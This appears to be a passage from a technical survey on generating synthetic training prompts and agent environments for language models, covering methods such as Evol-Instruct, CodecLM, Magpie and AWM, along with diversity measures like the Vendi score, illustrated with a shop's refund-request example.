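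The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 of these instructions and compared it with Vicuna, a similar model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. In blind comparisons by human judges, the new model's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test of 218 instructions, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test. The team had deliberately included more difficult instructions in its test, which may have favoured a model trained on difficult prompts.

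Evol-Instruct still relies on people to decide what makes a prompt harder, which varies by subject. For example, a stricter limit on running time makes sense for a programming task but not for a chat. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way for a model to decide this instead. The model lists ways to complicate a given instruction, makes a plan, carries it out and then corrects anything unreasonable in the result.

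The deepening operations mostly add information, but real requests often leave it out, as Kim and colleagues found with coding agents. After four rounds, the shop's kettle message might read like an exam question. The shop could add an operation that deletes something the assistant needs, such as the order number.

### Replacing examples with keywords and attributes

A generator given examples tends to write prompts that resemble them. *CodecLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving the generator keywords instead. A strong model "encodes" each seed as a use case and a list of skills. For the kettle message, the use case might be "customer service request" and the skills "refund rules" and "order lookup". The same model then "decodes" these keywords by writing several new prompts that fit the use case and need those skills.

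Two more steps adapt the prompts to the model that will train on them. In the first, the strong model comes up with ways to make a prompt of this type harder and applies one at random. For a business plan, it might add a comparison with competitors. In the second, both the strong model and the model in training answer the prompt, and the strong model scores both answers on a ten-point scale. The program keeps the prompt if the scores differ by more than 3. Otherwise it sends the prompt back to be made harder, up to four times in all. More than 70% of the final data came from the first pass.

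Wang, Li and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time. Using ChatGPT as the judge, they measured how often a small LLaMA model's answers beat or tied with those of Gemini-Pro, the strong model. The figure was 72.0% after training on Self-Instruct data, and it rose to 75.2% with keywords alone, 77.5% with the tailored complications added and 79.8% with the filter as well. With roughly 200 test instructions, each step adds only about five wins or ties, so the order of the methods is more convincing than the size of any single gain.

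The seeds for this experiment came from part of the same benchmarks the team used for testing, so they matched the test unusually well. To see how much this mattered, the team randomly discarded some of the keywords and generated more prompts from the rest, keeping the total constant. The model did about as well with at least 60% of the keywords as with all of them, but it did worse with fewer. This suggests that a seed set can have some gaps without much harm, at least if the missing seeds resemble the others. The same can't be assumed for seeds that are missing because customers phone instead of typing, since those may differ from the rest.

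Keywords such as "refund rules" also lose much of what made the kettle message informative, including the missing box and how the customer wrote. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) describes a similar approach for code, where losing the original wording probably matters less. A model extracts the programming concepts from a human-written function, then writes a new task from those concepts with a randomly chosen difficulty and type.

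Keywords can also come from a list instead of seeds. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) call their version AttrPrompt. They asked ChatGPT which attributes matter for a news article, chose the best of its suggestions, and did the same for the possible values of each attribute. The program then fills a template with random values to request, for example, a short piece of investigative journalism on defence spending, set in North America. Five writing styles, six regions, two lengths and a set of subtopics gave 600 combinations for each news category.

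Plain requests for a news article in a given category produced a very lopsided dataset. A classifier placed 68% of the articles in North America and 0.7% in Africa. Classifiers trained on AttrPrompt data did better than those trained on the plain-request data, and AttrPrompt matched the plain method's results at 5% of the query cost. Both datasets still had a much smaller vocabulary than real news articles.

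AttrPrompt uses no example texts, but people still decide which attributes and values go on the list. If "has thrown the box away" isn't a value, the generator will write about it only by accident. Choosing values at random also makes them about equally common, which they rarely are in practice. The shop can instead use the counts from its log to draw each type of complaint as often as customers make it.

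### Personas and syllabuses

A persona is a short description of a person, such as a night-shift nurse who buys most things online. The developer adds it to the request and asks for a message that this person might send. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presents Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas built automatically from web data. The Decoder's *Tencent researchers unleash an army of AI generated personas for data generation* describes the two methods the team used. In one, a model reads a web text and infers a person from it. In the other, it starts from an existing persona and invents someone connected to them, such as a patient or a hospital porter for the nurse.

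The best-known result is in mathematics. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation*, DAIR.AI's summary of the work, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.9% on the MATH benchmark after training on 1.07 million persona-based problems. That matched a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, a far larger model. The score was impressive for mid-2024, but it doesn't show that the personas caused it, since a million problems written without them might also have helped a great deal.

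The human information in Persona Hub comes from web text, which reflects the people who write on the web or get written about. Nemotron-Personas-USA takes its mix of ages, occupations and regions from US Census statistics, according to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026). *DeepPersona* draws its list of human attributes from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. Census data can correct the proportions of a population, but it doesn't record what people ask shops. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that neither Nemotron-Personas-USA nor the public release of Persona Hub, which has 200,000 personas, includes search queries. The generator therefore has to guess how being a nurse affects a refund request, and it may fall back on stereotypes.

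Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, start from school subjects instead. Their method, GLAN, works downwards:

1. GPT-4 lists the fields of human knowledge and divides them into disciplines. Human annotators vote on which to keep, and 126 remained.
2. For each discipline, GPT-4 lists the subjects a student should learn, usually 100 to 200 of them.
3. For each subject, GPT-4 writes a syllabus of 10 to 30 class sessions, with about five key concepts in each.
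4. The program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts, and GPT-4 writes a homework question that uses them. GPT-3.5, which was faster, writes the answer.

This gives between 126,000 and 756,000 class sessions, from which the team generated 10 million questions with answers. Unlike the 37 billion contexts, the sessions are meant to differ in content, but some overlap. For example, calculus appears under both physics and mathematics, and the team left such repeats in.

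Training on this data raised the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 43.4 to 80.8. GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in the training data, scored 74.1. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely changed, from 62.3 to 62.9. GLAN therefore seems to have mainly helped the model use what it already knew, rather than teaching it new facts.

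The annotators' votes are very little human labour for 10 million examples. But GLAN also takes its whole structure from human education, which affects what it can produce. Retailing is one of its subjects, so it could easily produce a homework question about returns policies, but it has no step that would lead to a message from an annoyed customer.

### Starting from a blank chat template

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts from almost no input. Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed format, with one marker before the user's message and another before the model's reply. The researchers give Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model predicts what comes next, it writes a plausible user message. The program then submits that message as a normal prompt and records the reply.

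They generated 4 million pairs like this. The smaller of their two generators, with 8 billion parameters, wrote 3 million prompts in about an hour and a half on four GPUs, then took another 50 hours to write the replies. A thousand pairs cost about $0.12 with this generator and $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter one. A developer can steer the method by adding a description of the chatbot before the marker. The shop, for example, could describe an assistant that handles refunds.

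On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-8B won 25.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, after fine-tuning on 300,000 filtered Magpie pairs. It won 14.6% after training on 652,000 WildChat conversations, and 7.2% after training on 100,000 Self-Instruct pairs generated with Llama 3. WildChat's replies came from older GPT models and Magpie's from Llama 3, so the comparison does not show that prompts from a blank template are better than real ones. A fairer test would have Llama 3 answer the WildChat prompts too.

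Magpie was weaker in maths. The same model scored 47.9 on GSM8K, against 71.7 for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because few of the spontaneous prompts involve reasoning. Adding 150,000 prompts steered towards maths, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1.

As with the "zero data" methods, the human material is in the generator's training data. Meta had trained Llama-3-Instruct on more than 10 million examples, and the blank template draws out some of what the model learned from them. Xu and colleagues report that this works even when the fine-tuning loss ignored the prompts, and suggest that models implicitly memorise the kinds of prompts they see. A blank template can only bring out prompts like those in the data another company used to train the model, and that data doesn't include the shop's customers.

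### Active generation

All of these methods can produce the whole dataset before training begins. In active generation, the developer alternates between the two, and the weaknesses of the model in training, called the student, determine which seeds to expand next. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, tested this in December 2025. Each round has four steps:

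1. The student answers the questions in the seed set.
2. A scoring rule ranks the seeds, and the program selects 1,000.
3. A stronger model, the teacher, writes a new question based on each selected seed and then answers it, showing its reasoning.
4. The new examples join those from earlier rounds, and the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on all of them. This student starts the next round.

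The experiments used four student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with a different dataset: school maths, competition maths, logic puzzles and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o was the teacher for the first three. New Game of 24 puzzles came from taking a solved puzzle, replacing two of its numbers with unknowns and solving for other values.

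The most successful scoring rule was also one of the cheapest. It selects the questions on which the student is least sure of its own answer. If the student's answer to question $x$ has $n$ tokens $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n$, the score is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gave to each token as it wrote. A student that gives every token a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.11, and one that gives every token 0.6 scores about 0.51. The rule requires neither a correct answer nor a second model. It even worked better than scoring the student on the correct answer.

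As a baseline, the researchers picked seeds at random, which is equivalent to generating the whole dataset in advance. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best rule. If active generation took 3,000 examples to reach a given accuracy, random selection would take 4,000 to 6,000. These figures use whichever rule did best on each dataset, so a developer who has to choose one rule beforehand should expect a somewhat smaller reduction in data.

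The more elaborate rules were disappointing. Having the teacher judge the student's answers helped somewhat, but it used so many tokens that Kessler and colleagues recommend using them for more training data instead. Two rules designed to make the selection varied did little better than chance. Using a separate model to rate answers did worse than chance on the Game of 24, apparently because the model rated long answers higher.

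The researchers also looked at why selection works even though the teacher changes each question considerably. The difficulty of a single new question had little to do with the difficulty of its seed. But the median difficulty of a set of seeds was strongly related to the median difficulty of the questions generated from it, so a batch of hard seeds produced a harder batch of questions.

All four datasets have definite right answers, which makes uncertainty easy to interpret. In the shop, the student may be unsure about the kettle message because it hasn't learned the refund policy, or because the customer left out the order number. Expanding the message is useful in the first case, but in the second it is useful only if the teacher's response asks for the number. Scoring rules can also shift the subject matter of a dataset. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) presents a method whose low-scoring seeds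 are mechanical tasks such as sorting numbers, while its high-scoring ones include discussing stereotypes and writing recommendation letters. A developer who expanded only the high-scoring seeds would end up with few mechanical tasks, even though some office software needs them.

### Expansion in recent technical reports

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 use several of these ideas, often without the original names. The Sage report (2026) breaks down search queries in a way similar to CodecLM's encoding. Seed-Coder (2025) draws writing styles at random, which is a form of attribute prompting, but it takes the styles from existing instructions rather than from a list suggested by a model. Du and colleagues (2025) added complexity, as in Evol-Instruct, and also used tasks aimed at a model's mistakes, which resembles active generation.

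Some work also still relies on simple variations of real examples. The CPU-ARC project (2026) expanded its real requests only about tenfold this way, compared with 300-fold for Self-Instruct's seeds.

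## Measuring the variety that seeds add

To find out whether seeds add variety, a developer needs to measure how much the prompts in a set differ from one another. There are several ways to do this, and they can give conflicting results for the same set.

### The Vendi score

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted an idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. A wood with ten equally common tree species has an effective number of ten. If one of the ten accounts for almost every tree, the number is close to one. The Vendi score does the same for a dataset without requiring anyone to sort the items into species. It needs only a function that gives the similarity $k(x_i, x_j)$ of any two items, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical.

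To calculate it, put the similarities of all $n$ items in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, divide by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can be treated like the shares of different species. The score is

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. Suppose the shop has four messages, two copies of the kettle message and two copies of a complaint about a double charge, and the two subjects have a similarity of 0. Then

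$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvalues of $K/4$ are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The sum comes to $\log 2$, so the score is 2. Four copies of one message would score 1, and four messages with nothing in common would score 4. If the messages in each pair were only half alike, with a similarity of 0.5, the score would be about 3.5.

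Uneven proportions also lower the score. A set with 90 copies of the kettle message and 10 of the double charge scores 1.4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of related scores that handle uneven proportions differently. Some respond more to rare items, and one responds mostly to duplicates.

None of these scores measures quality. A thousand strings of random words might well score higher than a thousand sensible refund requests, so Friedman and Dieng advise using their score alongside a measure of quality.

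The Vendi score also depends heavily on the similarity function. For text, developers usually rely on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If every pair in a set of 1,000 prompts has a similarity of 0.7, the set's Vendi score is about 15. If a different embedding model put every pair at 0.5, the same prompts would score about 63. A Vendi score therefore means little by itself, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model and similarity function.

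### Cheaper measures

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose DCScore, which is faster to compute on large datasets. It treats every item as its own category and asks how easily a classifier could tell that item from the rest:

$$\text{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(K_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. With $\tau = 0.1$, each of the shop's four messages gets a probability of one half, because one other message is identical to it, and the total is again 2. With $\tau = 1$, the total is only 1.5, and even four messages with nothing in common would total 1.9.

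Two simpler measures use only the wording. The duplicate rate is the share of prompts that exactly repeat another prompt. N-gram diversity is the number of distinct $n$-word sequences divided by the total number of $n$-word sequences.

| Measure | What raises it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rate | Exact repeats | The kettle request with "toaster" put in |
| N-gram diversity | New wording | The same situation in different words |
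| DCScore | Items that are easy to tell apart | Differences the embedding model ignores |
| Vendi score | Many dissimilar items in even proportions | The same, and whether the proportions are realistic |

N-gram diversity for single words is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. It is 0.5 for the pair "Write a refund request for a broken kettle" and "Write a refund request for a broken toaster". Rewording the second sentence as "Ask for your money back on a toaster that stopped working" raises it to 0.84, though the rewording adds no new situation.

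### The same task with and without seeds

The most direct comparison of seeded and seed-free generation is in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026). They were interested in self-play, where a narrow set of tasks can become narrower with each round, but their experiment involved no training. They used the 175 Self-Instruct seeds as a reference pool and generated 1,000 queries under each of eight conditions.

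In four of the conditions, a different model wrote queries with no seeds. The other four each used seeds differently. In-context expansion works like Self-Instruct, and single-seed evolution works like Evol-Instruct. Topic prompting supplies only a subject area, and dataset-as-seed prompting draws on the whole pool.

| Condition | Queries | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| No seeds, DeepSeek-V4 | 1,000 | 12.0 |
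| No seeds, GPT-5.5 | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| No seeds, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 | 1,000 each | Lower than 11.1 |
| In-context expansion and single-seed evolution | 1,000 each | Close to the pool's |
| Topic prompting | 1,000 | In between |
| Whole dataset as seed | 1,000 | 29.1 |
| The seed pool itself | 175 | 20.0 |

Using the whole pool as seeds made the output about 2.4 times as varied as the best seed-free output. The same 175 seed tasks gave quite different scores depending on how the generator used them. Seeding produced broader coverage than seed-free generation "in most cases".

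The seeds also changed what the queries were about. When Yu, Mou and colleagues plotted all the queries by meaning in two dimensions, the queries from all four seeded methods had moved closer to the seed pool. Without seeds, each model's queries clustered in its own regions of the plot.

This is good evidence that seeds can add variety, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's text doesn't name the embedding model or the similarity function, and a different choice of either could change both the scores and the ratio between them. The result also comes from a single, unusual pool of seeds, whose 175 tasks cover many kinds of work. A random 175 messages from the shop's log would include dozens of similar complaints about appliances, so using them as seeds might add much less variety.

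The comparison between 29.1 and 20.0 is weaker than the one between 29.1 and 12.0, because the pool that scored 20.0 has only 175 items, while the generated sets have 1,000. A small sample usually misses some of the rarer kinds of item, so it tends to score lower than a large sample from the same source. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) measured this effect on photographs in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*. With one common similarity function, the score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images, but with another it was still rising at 20,000. If the same people had written 1,000 seed tasks, their pool might have scored well above 20, so the result doesn't show that the generator exceeded the variety of its human source.

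A better prompt might also have helped the seed-free models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and measured the effective rank of the answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score. When they told each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the average effective rank of a single model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9 without any seeds.

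But the number of ideas hardly changed. A language model labelled the main idea of each answer, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3 with the plain prompt and 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The count is rough, because the model failed to classify many more of the reworded answers than of the plain ones. Some of the increase in Yu, Mou and colleagues' experiment could likewise reflect more varied phrasing rather than more kinds of task. Labelling the 1,000 queries by task would help to settle this.

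### How variety changes with scale

A thousand queries is a small dataset. In their report on Adaption's data generator, Singh and colleagues used no seeds and tested datasets of 200 to 20,000 samples. They wrote eight dataset descriptions of one or two sentences each, including customer support for a bank, used-car advertisements in Serbian and hotel reviews, and gave them to the generator and five general-purpose models. They measured variety mainly with DCScore, on a scale that seems to run up to 1.

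For the medical dataset, the score depended heavily on how many samples they requested at a time. Requesting one at a time gave a score of 0.03 or less for every general-purpose model tested, which is close to total collapse. Batches of 100 did better, and asking for as many samples as would fit in one reply did best. They used this last approach for the other comparisons, but report the test of request sizes only for the medical description.

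To compare datasets of different sizes fairly, they drew 2,000 samples at random from each. The changes between datasets of 2,000 and 20,000 were:

| Generator | Change in DCScore | Exact duplicates at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −15% | 8.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | −8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −7% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Roughly flat | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.4% | 18.8% |
| Adaption's product | +7% | 0.0% |

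DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stable score doesn't indicate high variety, since nearly a fifth of its prompts were already duplicates at 2,000. Specifying a tone or an output format in the descriptions also lowered the five general-purpose models' variety scores by 15% to 22%, but didn't change the score of Adaption's product.

Adaption tested its own product and chose the descriptions, the measures and the rivals' settings. The rivals were plain models with reasoning switched off, while the product is a system built for this job. A developer could remove exact duplicates from any of the datasets with a few lines of code, or use attributes and personas to vary the requests. The declines are more believable than the ranking because each is a comparison of a model with itself.

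The report can't show what seeds would have added, because none of its diversity comparisons includes a seeded method or a human-written dataset. Singh and colleagues also didn't report how varied their real medical test queries were.

The fine-tuning results are still a reason to avoid careless seed-free generation. A judge model ranked the answers of Llama-3.3-70B and five fine-tuned versions of it. The version trained on Adaption's data came first on 54% of the test prompts, and the original model on 25%. The best of the other fine-tuned versions came first on 9%, so training on 20,000 samples from a leading model seems to have made the model worse. However, the datasets differed in quality as well as variety, and Qwen3.5-9B did best without fine-tuning.

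### Why models repeat themselves

When a model gets the same request a thousand times, with no memory of its earlier replies, the replies differ only because it picks each token partly at random. If one reply is much more likely than the others, most of the thousand will resemble it.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the people who rate model answers. Developers often train models to produce answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer familiar text. The researchers tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. In each pair, both answers were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The researchers measured typicality as the probability that a pretrained model gave to the text.

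They model the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as its true usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model's probability. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the pretrained model. Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the pretrained model. Among answers that are equally useful, the trained model then has probabilities

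$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences between common and rare answers. Suppose a pretrained model, when asked to write a refund request, writes about a broken appliance 50% of the time, a wrong size 30% and a gift without a receipt 20%. With $\gamma = 3$, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. This shift comes from the raters' slight preference for the usual message, not from any dislike of the gift message.

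The theory can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems at successive stages of Tülu 3's training. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. The score for a plain request was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore came before preference training, the stage the theory describes.

They address this by asking for several answers at once, each with its probability, which kept the score at around 30% throughout Tülu's training. They also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each of several prompts, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. The small models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% after fine-tuning on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested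 in lists of five, and to 36.1% when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

A plain list therefore recovered much of the benefit, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding about batches. In a list, each new answer can depend on the earlier ones. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities did no better than asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes did worse.

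Using several generators may add less variety than hoped. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests drawn from WildChat and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In the detailed results for 25 of these models, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

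Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the first result, with an average similarity of 0.805 in their own sample, but they dispute what it means. They compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. Some of the repetition was still real, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often as these pairs did, and 80.5% of the new answers about time mentioned a river.

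Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers, because neither has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them. Both studies also fix the subject of each request. In Yu, Mou and colleagues' experiment, the models could choose their own subjects and differed markedly from one another. A mixture of generators might therefore widen the range of subjects more than the range of ideas within each one.

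### Variety and real demand

A varied set of prompts can still be a poor match for what people ask. Suppose 60% of the refund requests in the shop's log concern faulty goods, 25% wrong sizes, 10% double charges and 5% gifts, and treat the four types as completely dissimilar. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, measures the mismatch between the log and a generated set, where $p_i$ is a type's share of the log and $q_i$ is its share of the set. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical.

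| Generated set | Vendi score | Divergence from the log |
|---|---|---|
| The four types in the log's proportions | 2.8 | 0 |
| The four types in equal numbers | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| Four types of request that no customer makes | 4.0 | Infinite |

The Vendi score is lowest for the perfect match and the same for the other two sets. The shop may have good reason to train on the second set, since it gives the model more practice with gifts. But using that set as a test would give a misleading estimate of next month's success rate.

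Adaption's product may have the same trade-off. It was the most varied generator but scored 7.5 out of 10 for relevance to the description, compared with 8.9 for Claude Opus 5, so some of its extra variety could come from samples that fit the description less closely.

More variety isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety. How much variety is right also depends on the target. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities, the resulting distribution was close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a divergence of 0.12. Those frequencies are the right target for a question about web text, but the complaints a shop receives may not follow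 the same pattern.

This makes the output's shift towards the seed pool in Yu, Mou and colleagues' experiment at least as interesting as the higher scores. Seeds make the output more like whatever they contain. A shop would probably benefit from output that is closer to a log of real complaints, but not particularly from output closer to the Self-Instruct pool, which reflects what a group of researchers thought to write.

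The shop could check this by keeping half of its log out of the seeds and comparing the generated messages with real ones. If few of the unused messages have a close counterpart in the generated set, the generator is missing things customers ask for. If few generated messages resemble a real one, it is producing requests that customers don't make.

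## Generating environments for agents

An agent can't learn to handle the shop's messages, however varied they are, without a simulated shop to practise in. Generators can now write the software for the simulation too. The systems that do this differ mainly in the human or real-world material they start from, and one starts from little more than a list of names.

### From website names to working software

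Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model (AWM), an open-source pipeline that produced 1,000 environments. It starts from the names of 100 popular websites, taken from a public ranking. GPT-5 does the rest in five steps:

1. It proposes more websites and apps in the manner of Self-Instruct. A classifier drops those that mainly display content, such as news sites, because an agent can't change much on them. The program also drops near-copies and limits common categories such as online shopping. The final 1,000 scenarios include real services, such as Gmail and Jira, and invented ones, such as a pet-sitting marketplace.
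2. It writes ten tasks for each scenario. An agent must be able to do them with software tools rather than by clicking, and the user has already logged in.
3. It works out which database tables the tasks require and fills them with made-up records. A task about cancelling an order, for example, requires a table of orders with a status column. The average environment has 18 or 19 tables and 129 records.
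4. It lists the tools an agent would need and then writes the code for them, about 2,000 lines for 35 tools on average. Agents reach the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.
5. For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A language model reads this comparison along with a record of what the agent did, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

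The pipeline runs the code it generates and sends any errors back to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries at each part.

People supplied only website names as real-world examples, but they also chose the type of application, wrote the prompts and set the rules for a valid task. GPT-5 adds what it learned about Gmail or online shops from human text, which is probably enough to build a plausible shop with a refund tool. But GPT-5 would have to invent the returns policy, and the checking code would then enforce that policy.

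The tasks also differ from the shop's real requests because each one must include every detail the agent needs, such as a product number or a customer's name, so that the agent never has to ask. An AWM version of the kettle message would include an order number. Kim and colleagues' work on coding agents suggests that missing details like these are a large part of what makes real requests difficult.

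Much of the generated software has faults. Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of the environments. One model found at least one bug in 74% of them, and the other in 83%. Many of these bugs affect only unusual inputs, and only about 4% of attempts during training ran into a software error. More seriously, the two models judged 14% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked, meaning that a bug prevents the agent from completing them. The three models that Wang and colleagues trained never solved about a quarter of their tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are difficult, but if the inspections are right, many of those tasks may have been impossible.

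### Training in the generated environments

With limited computing power, Wang and colleagues used 526 of the environments, with 3,315 tasks, to train Qwen3 models of three sizes by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on three benchmarks that had played no part in generating the environments. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right software functions. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. MCP-Universe uses real tool servers for jobs such as finding places on a map. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

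| Training | BFCL v3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| AWM | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 imitating the software | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |

In the third row, the tasks and tools were the same as AWM's, but GPT-5 made up each tool's response instead of running code. AWM did better on all three benchmarks, which is good evidence that real code and a real database help. It was also faster, since simulating the tools takes a model call at every step. EnvScaler, a similar system, generates its 191 environments from existing sets of tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that those tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, which would explain why EnvScaler did best there and badly on BFCL.

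Training on ten environments made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse, probably because it learned the peculiarities of those ten. Training on 100 improved the model substantially, and training on 526 improved it more.

But the environments produced almost no improvement with an ordinary training setup, in which the agent sees the full history of the interaction. At each step, AWM's agents see only the start of the interaction and the three most recent turns, during both training and testing. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with the full history instead, it scored 55.4 on BFCL, compared with 54.9 for the untrained model and 64.5 for the model trained with the shortened history. The pattern on τ²-bench was the same.

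### Tool descriptions, code and abstract rules

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system from ByteDance and Renmin University that is unrelated to AWM despite the similar name, starts from more detailed material. It uses descriptions of real MCP tool servers, documentation for other tools, and product requirement documents, in which companies describe what a piece of software should do. A research agent then searches the web for real data on each subject and organises it into a database, which it enlarges over several rounds. A coding agent writes tools for the database and tests for them, and the program keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

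Many of the tasks start from a sequence of actions. The program maps which tools depend on which others, then takes a random walk through the map, favouring strong dependencies. In the shop, this walk might go from finding a customer to finding an order to issuing a refund. The sequence is run to get the right answer, and a language model then writes a request that would require those actions, without naming the tools. The other tasks start from a request, and the model writes code to solve it. In both cases, an agent tries the task five times, and the task is kept only if at least two attempts succeed.

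Walking through a tool map produces requests that the software can fulfil, but the map doesn't show which requests are common or whether anyone would make them. Real tool descriptions and the web supply real functions and data, respectively, but neither shows what people ask for, so they can't replace the shop's log.

Environments built from software repositories take more of the problem from people, who wrote the code and often the tests. Barber and Denain describe the standard arrangement, in which the environment is a repository at one point in its history, with some tests failing, and the agent has to make them pass. Work on command-line agents has adapted this idea. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including TerminalTraj, which builds tasks from repositories, and CLI-Gym, which starts with a working system and breaks it. CLI-Gym's approach makes the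 right result easy to define, since the system worked before, but the faults it introduces may not be the ones that occur in practice.

A generated environment is even easier to check when a simulator already exists. Coding models can translate a slow game simulator into a much faster one, and developers can then give both versions the same moves and compare what happens. An agent trained in one version should play equally well in the other. Developers have done this with Pokémon games, and have also had a model build a card-game environment from rules it collected on the web. Agreement between the two simulators shows that the translation is accurate, but an accurate translation also copies any mistakes in the original.

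At the other extreme, the rules can be entirely invented. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short theme, which a model expands into goals, rules and rewards. Coding agents then write the software, typically a small text game with about six possible actions. In some of the games, poison restores health and water reduces it, so an agent has to learn the rules by playing. To check that scores depend on skill, Zhang and colleagues have a weaker and a stronger model play each game, and discard the game if the weaker model consistently scores higher.

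This work also includes a small test of human input, in which a model wrote all 100 themes and people reviewed and edited 25 of them. After all the checks, 80% of the reviewed themes had produced a working environment, compared with 60% of the others. Reviewers helped mainly by fixing themes that were too abstract or repetitive, because such themes had led to inconsistent rules. With only 25 reviewed themes, some of the difference could be chance. But the result suggests that a few minutes of human review can help more at the start than later, when the reviewer would have to read hundreds of lines of code.

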